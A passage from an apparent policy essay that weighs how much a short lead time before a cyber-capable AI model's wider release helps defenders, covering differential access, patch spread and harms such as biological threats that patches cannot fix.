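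By this definition, the buffer for Mythos Preview probably opened before April 2026. In May 2025, Ee and Kraprayoon proposed that AI developers form small coalitions with companies such as Apple and CrowdStrike to find and fix flaws. Eleven months later, Anthropic did almost exactly that. Those eleven months could have been used to hire reviewers and help volunteer projects prepare, neither of which requires a new model.

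Ee and Kraprayoon more broadly propose "differential access", which means shaping who can use a model so that defenders gain the most over attackers. Developers would promote weaker models freely, manage access to stronger ones, and refuse the most dangerous to nearly everyone. This approach depends on whether developers can tell defenders from attackers, and whether defenders can use the models they get.

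They doubt that many hospitals and water utilities could use it without help. A hospital needs staff who can supervise a new tool and fit it into their work without disrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon want the government to pay for tools built for such places and for engineers to install them. A US programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch security flaws in hospitals' systems. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt likewise call the companies' programmes important but limited, and want the federal government to lead.

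This is a sensible plan, but few of its parts would fit into 143 days. Testing tools, buying them and training staff can easily take longer. The government would need to start before a developer announces the next model, and much of the benefit would come after the lead had ended.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes the approach that depends least on the length of the lead time. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm an ability causes once it has spread, without changing how far it spreads. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick staff into revealing passwords, a company can make staff addresses harder to find, train people to recognise the emails, or limit what a stolen password opens. A city can rehearse restarting its power grid.

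They recommend releasing models in stages to give people more time, and using the strongest models to fix flaws before weaker ones can exploit them. They don't specify how long this window is. Their other measures keep working after everyone has the model. Their plan is to identify risks, choose responses, measure the results and begin again, so its success depends on whether institutions can do this faster than models improve. They accept that this will be hard, and note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well known.

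### Does early access favour large firms?

Selected access helps organisations that are already strong, as its supporters admit. Ee and Kraprayoon write that it draws a sharp line between "the AI haves and have-nots". Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes fears of a global gap in which a few governments and institutions negotiate access while most countries get none. Z.ai appealed to the same concern in its call for an "open shield", which Axios reported.

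Late admission leaves less time for patches to spread before the window closes. On 2 June, day 56 of the window, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In the example, if one of them found a flaw on its first day, the patch would have reached about 63% of systems by the end of the window, compared with 90% for a flaw found on day 0.

The usual reply is that large vendors write the software everyone else uses. This is a good reply for a hospital, which needs Microsoft's patch much more than it needs Mythos Preview, but a weak one for a small software company or a volunteer project, because nobody else is responsible for fixing its code.

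Mosk found one benefit for vendors without access to the model. Independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They probably switched because the partners were now finding the flaws themselves. This gave other vendors more help, but that help depended on what researchers found worth their time and did not replace having the model.

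The more serious worry is that a restriction might delay defenders for longer than attackers. In the model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a restriction gives capable attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than the excluded defenders do. Some governments may already need no substitute. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have similar abilities already or to develop them in slightly less than a year. Withholding Mythos Preview from a foreign hospital's software supplier does nothing to protect against a state that already has such abilities.

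The restriction may still stop an ordinary criminal group that can't build or steal such a model. Whether it is worthwhile therefore depends partly on which attackers do the most damage, and neither these models nor Mosk's data show which do.

### Could an announcement speed up rivals?

Chainguard says that in the PHP case, a warning that something was coming was enough for it to find the flaw. An AI announcement could have a similar effect by showing competitors that an ability is possible and valuable. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, attackers put more effort into getting a model when they expect more from it, which shortens the useful lead time.

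The timing of GLM-5.3 fits this worry, but it isn't enough to show that Anthropic's announcement made any difference. Mosk says that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and that the ability came from better reasoning about code. Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments, and announced it four months after Mythos Preview. But Z.ai had its own reasons to want a model good at security work, and its earlier models were already improving at it.

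Secrecy would also have been difficult to maintain, because a sudden rise in patches from all of Glasswing's partners would have made people curious, as the work on KAISER did in 2017. The announcement helped defenders outside the programme too. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many organisations to search their own code for vulnerabilities with generally available models, which they could do without joining the programme. A developer could probably keep most of that benefit while saying less about how the model works.

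### Dangers without a patch

Software is unusually easy to repair. A vendor can write one patch and copy it to a billion machines at almost no cost, and each machine that installs it is safe from that flaw. But if an AI model made it easier to create a new biological virus, defenders with the same model would still have to develop a treatment, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

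A few months' delay would do little for most of that work. Toner's suggestions for biological threats include a universal flu vaccine, which nobody could develop in 143 days, and stockpiles of protective equipment, which a government could at least begin to buy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that restricting models gains a few months at most. They would put the effort into lasting defences that also work against people who never use AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

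Some harms might also be hard to undo. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of AI taking over jobs so quickly that widespread anger makes society unstable. Retraining workers afterwards would not restore stability the way a late patch closes a flaw. For such dangers, early warning is usually worth more than a short delay before release. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so. Governments could have started screening DNA orders more strictly then, without access to any restricted model.
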